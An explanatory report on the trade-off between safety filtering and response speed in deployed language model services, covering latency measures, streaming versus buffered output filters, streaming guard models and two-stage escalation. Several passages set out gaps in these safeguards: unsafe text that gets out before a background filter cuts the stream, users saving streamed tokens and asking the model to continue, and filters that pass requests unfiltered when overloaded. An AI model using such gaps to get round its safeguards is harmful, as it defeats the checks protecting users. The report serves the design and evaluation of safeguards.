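# Do Safety and Response Speed Trade Off in Deployed Language Model Services?

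## What speed, safety and a trade-off mean in a running service

A language model service runs a large language model on a user's text and sends back the answer, usually piece by piece as the model produces it. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the programming interfaces through which other companies build products on the same models. The models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies that run these services want answers to arrive fast. They also want the service to withhold harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon, while still answering the far larger number of people who ask for something harmless.

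Safety and speed sometimes conflict, but a service can put a great deal of work into safety without any user waiting longer. Many people in the field assume that the two aims conflict. *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the core trade-off of safety inspection as one in which a more thorough check catches more threats but takes more time. That is plausible, but "time" can mean several different delays.

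### One request, stage by stage

Gaikwad's draft describes the layers a request passes through in a typical service. The request first reaches a gateway, a program that verifies the account and picks a machine. Many services then run an input check, in which a guard (in the simplest case, a separate model) scores the prompt for harm and can stop the request. Prompts that pass wait in a queue until the machine running the main model has room. This wait is close to zero on a quiet service, but on a busy one it can be the longest part of the delay before the answer starts.

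The main model then processes the prompt, a stage engineers call prefill. The chips handle all the prompt's tokens in parallel and store intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Longer prompts take longer to process, though a chat message of a few dozen tokens adds almost no time. Epoch AI, a research group, timed this by sending very long prompts to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with reasoning switched off and asking for a one-word reply. On its fitted curve, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.34 seconds to produce a first token after a prompt of about 50,000 tokens, and 15.14 seconds after one of about 850,000.

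Generation follows, one token at a time, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. Models that reason before answering first generate a long stretch of text that the user may never see. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), the median delay before the first token from OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.9 seconds at the minimal reasoning setting and 22.3 seconds at the high one, in the same test scenario. Few other choices in a service change the delay by nearly as much.

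The output check and delivery come last. A service can hold text back until the check finishes, or run the check while the user is already reading. The text returns through the gateway and across the network.

Gaikwad gives an example budget for the delay before the first token: 15 milliseconds at the gateway, 45 for the input check, 180 for the model's own queue and prompt reading, and 12 for the output check, for a total of 252 milliseconds. These figures are not measurements. In a real service, a slow check can also make requests pile up in front of it, and the total delay then exceeds the sum of the parts.

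Measured speed also depends on where the timing is done. Gaikwad (2026), in the companion draft *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, distinguishes timing at the model engine from timing at the gateway. Timing at the engine leaves out the network and all safety filtering, so it misses any delay that an external guard adds for the user.

### Four measures of delay

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. For a model that hides its reasoning, the first piece means the first one the user can see, which *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) treats as a measure of its own, the time to first visible token. Generation speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives once the answer has begun. Total time combines them:

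total time = time to first token + (tokens in the answer ÷ generation speed)

Suppose a service delivers its first token after 0.4 seconds and then writes a 500-token answer, a little under 400 English words, at 100 tokens per second. The total is 0.4 + 5 = 5.4 seconds. (Strictly, only 499 tokens remain after the first, a difference of a hundredth of a second.)

Reported latency percentages for the same safety checks can differ widely, depending on whether they are measured against the time to the first token or the time to the complete answer. The two checks in Gaikwad's example take 57 of the 252 milliseconds before the first token, or 23%. If a 500-token answer then follows at 100 tokens per second, those 57 milliseconds are about 1% of the total time.

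Tail latency is the delay that the slowest requests exceed. The slowest 5% exceed p95, and the slowest 1% exceed p99. Averages hide the delay that guards add to the tail, because many guards pass most requests quickly and send a few suspicious ones to a slower, deeper check. If a guard takes 50 milliseconds for 98% of requests and 2 seconds for the other 2%, it adds 50 milliseconds to the median request and 89 on average, but raises p99 by about 2 seconds. Gaikwad advises at least 1,000 samples for a usable p99, which rules out many informal speed tests.

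Industry benchmarks set limits on these measures. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, allows a p99 time to first token of 2.0 seconds in its interactive test of the open model GPT-OSS 120B, and 15 milliseconds for each later token, or about 67 tokens per second. Its server test allows 3.0 seconds and 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 tokens per second.

### Why providers care

The best recent measurement of how waiting affects users comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Slow answers are usually long answers to hard questions, so a plain correlation between waiting and leaving would mean little. The study therefore adjusted for the model and the length of the answer. It also used days when a provider's servers were congested and the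 same model wrote similar answers more slowly for reasons unrelated to the visitor. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. The estimate from congestion alone was similar but less precise.

Most of the drop in the follow-up rate came from very long waits. Among the fastest 80% of conversations, with median waits of 10 to 40 seconds, the rate barely changed. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. A check that adds a quarter of a second to the site's median wait of 26 seconds lengthens it by about 1%. At the average rate of decline, that would lower the follow-up rate by about 0.02 points, far too little for the study to detect. The effect may differ on faster services. Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from a public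 research log, with a median wait of 6 seconds, and there most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. That log records times in whole seconds, so it can't be used to measure the effect of a 50-millisecond delay.

People do not always rate faster responses more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot whose first token arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and whose text then streamed at a fixed pace. The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. The participants were crowdworkers on assigned tasks who could not switch to a rival product, so the result is better evidence of how delay affects impressions than of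 whether it drives users away.

Providers act as though long delays matter a lot. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming agent, because some users faced waits long enough to make the interface look frozen. After users complained of worse answers, it called the change a mistake. OpenAI sells a Fast mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster, and it commits to exceeding 80 tokens per second 99% of the time.

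### Load and batching

Load is the number of requests a service is handling at once relative to its capacity. During generation, chips that run language models spend much of their time fetching the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve many users. Services therefore group requests into batches and produce the next token for every request in the batch together. Up to a point, adding requests to a batch greatly raises the service's total output and barely slows each user. Past that point, every user's text slows down, or the memory holding intermediate results fills up and new requests have to wait. For this reason, according to *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025), tuning a system for total output usually increases delay for individual users, and tuning it for shorter delays usually reduces total output.

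Adding load to a service lengthens waits much more when the service is already near full capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait equals the time needed to serve one request multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load as a fraction of capacity. The average wait is therefore one service time at 50% load and nine service times at 90%. Real services batch their work and do not follow the formula exactly, but their waits also rise steeply near full capacity.

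A speed test can miss this rise. Many testing tools send the next request only after the last one has finished, so an overloaded service receives less traffic and its tail latency looks acceptable. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) therefore calls for sending requests at a fixed rate, whether or not the service keeps up, and judging the result at p99. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) defines capacity as the highest request rate a service can sustain while meeting its latency targets.

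### Delay is not computing cost

A safety check uses chips, but it may not make the user wait. A large guard model that reads each prompt while the main model does adds no delay if it finishes before the main model's first token is ready, though it might use as much hardware as the main model uses to read the prompt. A tiny classifier that needs the complete answer before it gives a verdict uses almost no compute, but it can add a long delay. In the 5.4-second example above, the user would wait 5.4 seconds to see any text, instead of 0.4.

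In *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI offers developers this choice for checks on user input. A blocking check finishes before the main model starts, which saves the money that would be spent answering a rejected request. A parallel check runs alongside the model, which keeps latency down but wastes some work when the check rejects a request. Parallel checks are the default in OpenAI's software kit for building agents.

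When hardware is fixed, the extra computation for safety checks can slow responses. If a guard shares chips with the main model and adds 5% to the work of each request, a service at 90% load rises to 94.5%, and the average wait roughly doubles in a textbook queueing model. A provider that has spare chips, or the money to buy them, avoids that delay. Whether safety slows a service therefore often depends on the provider's budget, and any claim that it does should state the load and hardware used in the measurement.

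### Safety measures and how to score them

Developers have three main ways to make a service refuse harmful requests. They can train the model itself to refuse, which adds no extra step to handling a request. They can add guards, which may be separate models or small classifiers applied to the main model's internal activity. Or they can have the model reason before it answers, for instance about whether a request breaks the provider's rules, so that it generates extra tokens before the first visible one.

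The most common score for protection is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to extract harmful help that succeed. When a service shows text to the user before a guard has checked it, exposure also matters. Exposure is the harmful text the user sees before the guard stops the answer. At 100 tokens per second, a guard decision that arrives half a second late lets through about 50 tokens.

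Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be considered alongside speed and safety. Gaikwad gives the example of a guard that blocks every request within a millisecond. Such a guard is fast and stops every harmful request, but it is useless. His draft also separates a guard's own errors from refusals by the whole system, since a harmless request can fail because the guard flagged it, the model declined it, or the overloaded service turned it away. Tests need harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a process in Linux?", because a guard tested only on bland questions may still block them.

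Making a guard stricter usually lowers attack success but raises over-refusal, a trade-off that doesn't involve response time. Refusals also complicate speed comparisons because they are short. In the example service, a 30-token refusal takes 0.7 seconds and a full answer takes 5.4, so a model that refuses more will look faster on total time even if its engineering hasn't changed. Time to first token is affected much less, if at all.

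### What counts as a trade-off

A running service has a trade-off between safety and speed when, even with the best available engineering, making it safer makes it slower. More precisely, let F(d) be the lowest attack success rate achievable with a delay of at most d, among all configurations of the service that stay within a given computing budget and a given rate of over-refusal. This curve, called the frontier, never rises as d grows, because allowing more delay only adds options. The trade-off exists where the curve falls, but not where it is flat, because a longer delay in that range does not lower the attack success rate.

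A hypothetical service produces its first token in 0.4 seconds. A small guard needs 0.3 seconds to judge a prompt, and a large one needs 0.6. The service releases no text until the guard has approved the prompt.

| Configuration | Time to first token | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.4 s | 20% |
| Small guard, then main model | 0.7 s | 8% |
| Small guard alongside main model | 0.4 s | 8% |
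| Large guard alongside main model | 0.6 s | 3% |

A provider that moves from the first row to the second becomes safer and 0.3 seconds slower. This is not a trade-off, because the third row offers the same protection at the original speed. The second row is a badly configured service that could be faster with no loss of safety. The conflict between the third row and the fourth is real, since the fourth lowers attack success by five percentage points but takes 0.2 seconds longer. That conflict will last until someone moves the frontier by building a guard that is as good as the large one and finishes in 0.4 seconds. The only reason to choose the first row is that it uses the fewest chips.

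A correlation across products is weaker evidence still. Anthropic's *Reducing latency* advises developers who need speed to choose a faster model, and names the small Claude Haiku 5.5. But a smaller model differs from a larger one in more than speed, including how well it recognises disguised harmful requests. If fast products turned out to be less safe on average, model size could be a confounder that explains the pattern, and slowing one of them down might not make it safer. Evidence about the frontier has to come from changing one thing in one service while holding the rest fixed, and then asking whether a better arrangement would have avoided any resulting loss.

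## Filtering an answer before, during or after the user sees it

A guard that checks the prompt can run while the main model prepares its first token, but a guard that checks the answer must wait for the model to write the text it checks. The service can hold back each piece of text until it passes the check, which delays the response. Or it can send the text immediately and cut the answer off if the guard later flags it, which risks showing the user text that should have been blocked. Microsoft's Azure cloud, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenAI's Guardrails software library all let developers choose between these options, and all hold the text back by default.

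### What the vendors' settings give up

By default, Azure collects the model's output in a buffer and runs its classifiers on the buffered text. It sends the user each chunk that passes and ends the answer with an error if one fails, so the text arrives in blocks instead of word by word. In the alternative mode, which Microsoft's *Content streaming* calls Asynchronous Filter, Azure sends each token as soon as the model generates it and runs the classifiers in the background. Microsoft says filtering adds no delay in this mode.

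The drawback is that the stop signal can arrive late. Microsoft guarantees it only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens or 190 English words. That is half of a 500-token answer, and the example service of the previous section, at 100 tokens per second, writes it in 2.5 seconds. In one of Microsoft's sample logs, a user asks for the lyrics of a famous song, and the stream stops only after the filter's first verdict on the reply, which covers about 990 characters that have already been sent. Because Microsoft states the limit in characters rather than seconds, a faster model leaves the filter less time to meet it, about a third of a second at 750 tokens per second.

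Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers nearly the same two modes for Bedrock. According to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the synchronous default adds "some latency" because each chunk waits for its scan, while the asynchronous mode adds none and blocks only the chunks that come after a detection. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, presumably because a service can't edit text it has already sent. With Azure's background mode, Microsoft's promise to cover customers against copyright claims may no longer apply if the filter flags copyrighted material only after the user has seen it.

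The default in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* shows no output until every check has finished, whereas Azure and Bedrock hold back only one chunk or a few at a time. The fast setting still checks the prompt first, then streams the answer while the output checks run in parallel, and OpenAI warns that violating text may briefly appear. All three vendors describe the delay without giving figures, so developers have to measure how much the safe setting adds.

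Microsoft has widened access to its faster option, the background filter. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced it for approved, trusted customers with uses such as summarisation and code generation. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* still listed it as a preview for approved customers. By April 2026 it was generally available to all customers, and Microsoft advised using it for things like internal programming tools and keeping the default for things like public chatbots in regulated industries.

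Some developers switch to asynchronous filtering because the default feels slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, relays users' reports that changing the filter from default to asynchronous fixes Azure answers that arrive slowly and in big chunks. In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, one developer made the change and reported responses at "lightning speed". These anecdotes don't show how many developers switched or how much time they saved. Part of the complaint is also about text arriving unevenly more than about the total wait. The toolkit's documentation suggests a function that smooths the display, which developers can use without weakening the filter.

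According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, even the default setting lets a request complete unfiltered if the filter is down or cannot finish in time. The response then carries an error message that the customer's application has to look for. An overloaded filter may therefore reduce protection while the delay figures still look normal, so anyone who measures the speed of such a service has to count the unfiltered answers too.

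### Checking while the model writes

Holding text back adds much less delay if the main model keeps writing while the guard checks earlier text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guard model of about 4 billion parameters that judges an answer sentence by sentence. Finished sentences go into a buffer hidden from the user. While the guard checks the answer up to the end of one sentence, the main model writes the next, and the service releases each sentence only after the guard has passed it. The user therefore sees the answer about one sentence behind the model's writing.

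To estimate the delay, the team replayed test answers as simulated traces. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about 10 tokens each, and each call to the guard took 36 milliseconds on average. The team compared three arrangements at generation speeds from 20 to 320 tokens per second, counting only answers the guard let through to the end.

| Arrangement | Added to total time, 20 to 160 tokens/s | Added to total time, 320 tokens/s |
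|---|---|---|
| One check after the full answer | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Main model pauses for a check after every chunk | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Checks overlap with writing | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

The middle row is the time taken by 16 consecutive checks of 36 milliseconds each. Running the checks while the model writes removes most of that time, because at 160 tokens per second the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk and the guard finishes well before then. Only the last check, which has no chunk to overlap with, still adds its full 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds, so each overlapping check takes 4.75 milliseconds longer than the chunk. Fifteen of these delays plus the final check add up to about 107 milliseconds, close to the figure Yu and colleagues report.

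In the table, a single final check adds as little time as overlapping checks because the table counts total time. But a service that uses a single final check must either hide the whole answer until the end or show all of it unchecked. Overlapping checks mostly delay the first sentence. In the example service, the first token arrives after 0.4 seconds, nine more tokens take 0.09 seconds, and the check takes 0.036, so the user starts reading at about 0.53 seconds. That is about a third longer than the wait for a first token with no guard, but the checks add less than 1% to the total time of a 500-token answer.

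A guard that needs 36 milliseconds for each ten-token chunk can approve about 278 tokens per second, so a service that writes faster would deliver text at the guard's pace. Because each call reads the whole answer so far, the guard could get round this limit by judging two or three waiting sentences in one call. The user would then get larger blocks and wait at most about two guard calls for any sentence. Yu and colleagues' estimate is based on one call per chunk, so the accuracy of a guard that judges several sentences at once remains to be measured.

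Their timing is also a best case. The explanation assumes a chunk of average length, but at 160 tokens per second a four-token sentence gives the guard only 25 milliseconds, which is too little. The simulation also has no queue in front of the guard. A busy service shares its guard among many users, so p99 latency could differ considerably from the mean.

Checking partial text also makes the guard less accurate. Across five sets of test answers, the guard caught 90.5% of the unsafe ones within the first two sentences. Some of the rest got further before the guard flagged them, so users can still see unsafe text even if a service holds back every sentence until it is checked. Waiting longer for the same verdicts would not fix this, because the verdicts themselves are wrong. The guard also flagged 7.41% of the safe answers at some point. Those answers come from safety tests full of sensitive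 subjects, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, but a service that stopped 7% of its harmless answers midway would lose users however fast it was.

Guards trained only on complete answers did much worse on some of this material. On the team's own test set, where the text includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the open guards WildGuard-7B and LlamaGuard3-8B raised a false alarm at some point in 45% and 59% of the safe cases. On WildGuardTest, a public set of test answers, the version of SentGuard trained only on full answers caught 61% of unsafe answers within two sentences, while the version also trained on partial answers caught 89%. A provider that takes a guard built for finished text and runs it earlier may therefore save time but block more safe answers.

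Stopping unsafe answers early saves some computation. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard reached its verdict on unsafe answers after reading under 5% of their tokens, which saved about 450 tokens of generation per answer. Guards on most services stop only a small minority of answers, so the savings won't offset the computation spent checking the rest.

### Guards that judge every token

A guard can also give a verdict after every token. Harm is hard to recognise from half a sentence, and the first words of a dangerous answer are often perfectly ordinary. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, deal with this by training a guard, StreamGuard, to forecast. For each partial answer in the training data, they have several language models write 16 possible continuations. A second guard, which can take its time, then scores each completed answer for harm between 0 and 1, and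 the average becomes the training target:

target = (score of continuation 1 + … + score of continuation 16) ÷ 16

If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75, even if the partial answer contains nothing harmful yet. An opening that could continue in many ways gets a low target, even if the real answer later turned harmful. The guard learns to raise its score when the text is likely to become harmful, so the service has a chance to stop the answer before it does.

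Kavumba and colleagues tested the guard on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. The strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size trained to detect the point where text becomes harmful, flagged 89.9% by the end of the sentence and missed 7.9%. Even when a guard flags an answer by then, a service that shows text at once may already have shown most of the marked sentence. The test also counts a verdict only after the guard flags the text twice in a row, which makes the verdicts steadier but lets one more token through.

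Earlier alarms again came with more false alarms. When the team trained the guard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% of unsafe answers on time, but its false alarms on harmless answers with alarming words rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the mildest continuation lowered false alarms to 4.1% but also lowered on-time stops to 82.5%. The delay per decision should be the same in all these versions, because only the training targets differ.

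The team timed each guard on an NVIDIA H100 chip, starting from a text of 1,024 tokens and averaging the time per decision over the next 1,024. The averages ranged from 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest guard to 9.5 for the largest. A guard keeps pace with a stream as long as it decides faster than the main model writes, so the highest speed it can follow is one divided by its decision time, or about 420 tokens per second for the smallest guard and 105 for the largest.

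| StreamGuard version | Time per decision | Highest speed it can follow | Accuracy on answers (F1) | False alarms on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0.3 billion parameters | 2.4 ms | 420 tokens/s | 75.3 | 11.6% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.2 ms | 309 tokens/s | 80.2 | 6.3% |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3.7 ms | 271 tokens/s | 81.3 | 5.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 165 tokens/s | 81.0 | 6.0% |
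| Llama, 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 105 tokens/s | 81.9 | 4.5% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that falls both when a guard misses harmful answers and when it flags harmless ones. The fastest guard is clearly the worst, with more than twice as many false alarms as the largest. Among the others, the link between speed and accuracy is weak. The Gemma version with 1 billion parameters scores within a point of the largest guard on F1 and is more than twice as fast, which suggests that a guard's underlying model and training matter about as much as its size.

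Every guard kept up with the main model in the team's own tests, but those main models were slow. Llama 3 8B generated about 102 tokens per second there and Llama 3 70B about 10. In the closest pairing, the guard had 0.3 milliseconds to spare per token. Some commercial services are now much faster. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier generates up to 300 tokens per second with GPT-6 Astra in its programming tool Codex, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026). With GPT-6.1 Sol it generates up to 350, at six times the standard price, according to a Brazilian news report, Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026). In August, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for selected customers on chips from Er's company, Cerebras.

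Smaller open models run faster still. Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras*, a page of speed measurements, lists GPT-OSS 120B at 1,694 tokens per second on its high reasoning setting and 1,779 on its low setting. Artificial Analysis also measured about 3,400 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX hardware, but that was on a private test server before release, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

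So the largest StreamGuard, judging one token at a time, would fall behind all of these services. The smallest would keep up with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not at 750 tokens per second. Falling behind is a serious failure because the gap keeps growing. At 350 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 1.4 seconds to write. By then the largest guard would have judged 150 tokens, and it would need another 3.3 seconds for the rest.

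The guard could instead read several already-written tokens in one pass, as language models do when they process a prompt. At this speed, a guard that reads everything written since its last pass would take three or four tokens at a time, and the gap would stay at about seven tokens or fewer, provided that a pass over four tokens takes hardly longer than a pass over one. Kavumba and colleagues timed only single-token steps, and they expect specialised serving software to be faster than the simple set-up they used. However, they gave each guard its own chip, while a real service would share that chip among many conversations, which could slow the guard. The figures of 105 and 420 tokens per second are best read as limits of one arrangement.

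### How much unchecked text gets out

Suppose a service shows text immediately and checks it in the background. Let v be the generation speed in tokens per second, and r the time in seconds between the moment when the guard has enough text to recognise the harm and the moment when the service cuts the stream. Let n be the number of harmful tokens the guard must read before it can recognise them. Then:

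exposure ≈ n + v × r

The first term depends on the guard's judgement and does not change with the model's speed. A guard that needs to see a full sentence lets a sentence out whether the model writes quickly or slowly. The second term grows in proportion to speed, so if a provider doubles the speed of its model, the second term doubles unless the guard reacts in half the time.

The table gives the second term for a 500-token answer that is harmful from the start. The 10-millisecond column is close to the largest StreamGuard, and the 36-millisecond column is close to SentGuard. The half-second column represents a slow guard, such as one that writes out its reasoning before deciding.

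| Generation speed | Time to write 500 tokens | Tokens out, 10 ms guard | Tokens out, 36 ms guard | Tokens out, 500 ms guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens/s | 5.0 s | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| 350 tokens/s | 1.4 s | 4 | 13 | 175 |
| 750 tokens/s | 0.7 s | 8 | 27 | 375 |
| 1,750 tokens/s | 0.3 s | 18 | 63 | all 500 |

With a fast guard, a fast model exposes the user to one or a few extra sentences. With a slow guard, the extra exposure soon grows to most of the answer as model speed increases, and at 1,750 tokens per second the model finishes before the guard returns its first result. Background checking can then only prompt the application to delete text that is already on the screen.

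Faster generation also shortens the delay from holding text back. At 100 tokens per second, hiding a whole 500-token answer until a 36-millisecond check is done delays the first visible text from 0.4 seconds to about 5.4. At 750 tokens per second the first text appears at about 1.1 seconds, and at 1,750 at about 0.7. A provider that moves to faster hardware could therefore give up a small part of the speed gain to check the complete answer, rather than fragments, before showing any of it. The user would still get the full text several seconds sooner than before. In this respect faster generation makes safety easier, as long as the provider changes the setting along with the hardware. If it keeps the background setting and the old guard, exposure goes up.

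Guards like SentGuard are language models, so the chips that speed up the main model could in principle speed them up too. Small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, as some of Anthropic's do, can also be fast, but each works only with the model it was trained on.

### What already-shown text can do

Exposing the same number of tokens can be almost harmless or a complete failure, depending on the kind of harm. An insult or a lurid description does its damage when somebody reads it. People read about four words a second, so in the 2.5 seconds the example service takes to write 1,000 characters, a reader gets through about ten of the 190 words. If the application deletes the passage when the stop signal arrives, most of it goes unread. Microsoft recommends this redaction but leaves customers to build it, and without it the offending text stays on display.

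Deletion does not protect against dangerous instructions, because the person who asked for them wants to keep them. Someone who calls the model through a programming interface controls the receiving software and can save each token as it arrives. In 190 words, a model may give a whole recipe for something simple but only a fragment of a long laboratory procedure. However, a determined user can ask the model to continue from the step where the last answer broke off. A limit of 1,000 characters per answer therefore does not limit how much one person can collect, unless the provider also checks prompts or suspends accounts after repeated alarms.

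Background checking works even less well for personal data, because a telephone number or a password is only a few tokens long. Even the 10-millisecond guard would catch it too late on a fast model. A service has to check such text before releasing it.

Background checking is a poor fit for agents, which are models that take actions through other software, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. The instruction for an action is often only a few dozen tokens long, and a check that finishes after the software has carried out the action can't reverse it. But it is convenient to pause for a check before the action, since the instruction is complete before anything happens and nobody is reading it word by word. A 36-millisecond check before each of 100 actions adds 3.6 seconds to a task that probably takes minutes, while a one-second check adds 100 seconds, which a user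 would notice.

A developer can therefore stream ordinary chat while a guard checks it in the background, and hold actions until the guard has approved them. AWS lets the developer set the mode in each request, so one application can use both modes. Azure applies one mode to a whole deployment, so a developer who wants both has to run the chat and the agent on separate deployments.

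## Fast guards, slow guards and OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

A guard that takes two seconds to check text on its way to the user causes a noticeable delay, while one that takes 10 milliseconds goes almost unnoticed. The slower guard may still be worth using if it catches more harm without blocking more harmless requests. Developers mostly use the extra time to run a larger model or to let the guard write out its reasoning before it decides. OpenAI uses written reasoning for some of its most sensitive checks, in an internal tool called the Safety Reasoner.

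### A guard that reads the policy

Most guards learn from examples. People label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and a model trains on the labeled texts, without the policy itself, until it can reproduce the labels. Such a guard is fast and cheap to run, but the company has to retrain it when the policy changes.

The Safety Reasoner reads a policy and a text, writes out how the policy applies to the text, and then gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it on labelling tasks and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts. Staff can change what it blocks by editing the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI released an open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, at the same time, in sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A gaming forum could use it to enforce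 its own rule about posts that discuss cheating.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the hardest test gave each model several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The other two tests used OpenAI's public moderation set from 2022 and ToxicChat, a set of real queries to an open-source chatbot.

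| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B, the untuned original | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B, the untuned original | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

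Training on policy judgments added 11 to 14 points on the hardest test without making the models larger. Making the open guard six times larger, which requires more computation, added under 3 points there and nothing on the public sets. The table can't be used to judge the value of the reasoning itself, because every model in it reasons and OpenAI published no timings with the scores.

The table also leaves out conventional classifiers. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for the more complex risks. It recommends the reasoning guard when a harm is new or changing, when examples are scarce, or when speed matters less than a verdict with reasons. By OpenAI's account, the main benefit of the extra time is flexibility.

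In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing for safety reasoning. It often starts a new model under strict policies, uses a lot of computing to enforce them, and adjusts them as it learns which risks turn up. If a provider added that work without adding chips, a service at 75% load would rise to 89%, and the average wait in a textbook queue would go from three service times to about eight. With 19% more chips, the load would stay at 75%.

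OpenAI avoids much of the delay by running the reasoner on only part of its traffic. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers select the relevant content for the reasoner to review. In some cases OpenAI also runs the reasoner in the background while the user reads, accepting that the user may see some unsafe content in return for a faster response.

### What two-stage screening does to the delay

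Let t1 be the time the fast guard takes, t2 the time the slow guard takes, and f the share of requests that the fast guard escalates, meaning that it passes them on to the slow one. Every request waits for t1, and a share f also waits for t2:

mean delay = t1 + f × t2

If a fast guard takes 40 milliseconds, a slow guard takes 2 seconds and the provider escalates 5% of requests, the mean delay is 40 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 140 milliseconds. But 95% of requests wait 40 milliseconds and the other 5% wait 2.04 seconds. If the provider halves the escalated share to 2.5%, the mean drops to 90 milliseconds but p99 stays at 2.04 seconds. To bring p99 down to 40 milliseconds, the provider has to escalate fewer than 1% of requests.

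Running both guards alongside the main model offsets part of the delay they add. The example service takes 0.4 seconds to produce its first token, so the 40-millisecond check adds no wait, and an escalated user waits about 1.6 seconds longer than everyone else. The formula also assumes that the slow guard has no queue of its own.

Most of the people who wait have asked for nothing harmful. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and the fast guard escalates 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Then

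f = 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.051

and about 98% of the escalated requests are harmless. They also don't come from a random 5% of users. A microbiology student or a crisis counsellor may trigger the slow check on most of their questions, so for them the service is simply slow.

A provider can escalate fewer requests by making the fast guard less sensitive, but the slow guard never checks the requests that the fast one lets through. If the fast guard escalates 99% of harmful requests and the slow guard recognises 95% of those, the system catches 94%. If the fast guard escalates only 80%, the system catches 76%, and no amount of extra reasoning by the slow guard can raise that above 80%. That is why OpenAI describes its first-stage classifiers as high-recall. A better fast guard would resolve the conflict between speed and safety by escalating fewer harmless requests while still escalating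 nearly all the harmful ones.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule for escalation at Google DeepMind. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. A low score clears the prompt and a high score flags it at once. Only prompts in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the most obvious attacks don't wait for the slow check either. In one test, consulting Flash on 8% of prompts was faster than running it on all of them and gave a lower error rate, and one version of the system cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. The error bars were wide, and the test covered only requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the guard. Anthropic also runs a two-stage system.

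### Comparisons that leave false alarms uncontrolled

Any guard can catch more harm by flagging more content, so a fair comparison of fast and slow guards sets their thresholds to produce the same false alarm rate, then measures how much harm each one catches. Many published comparisons don't do this.

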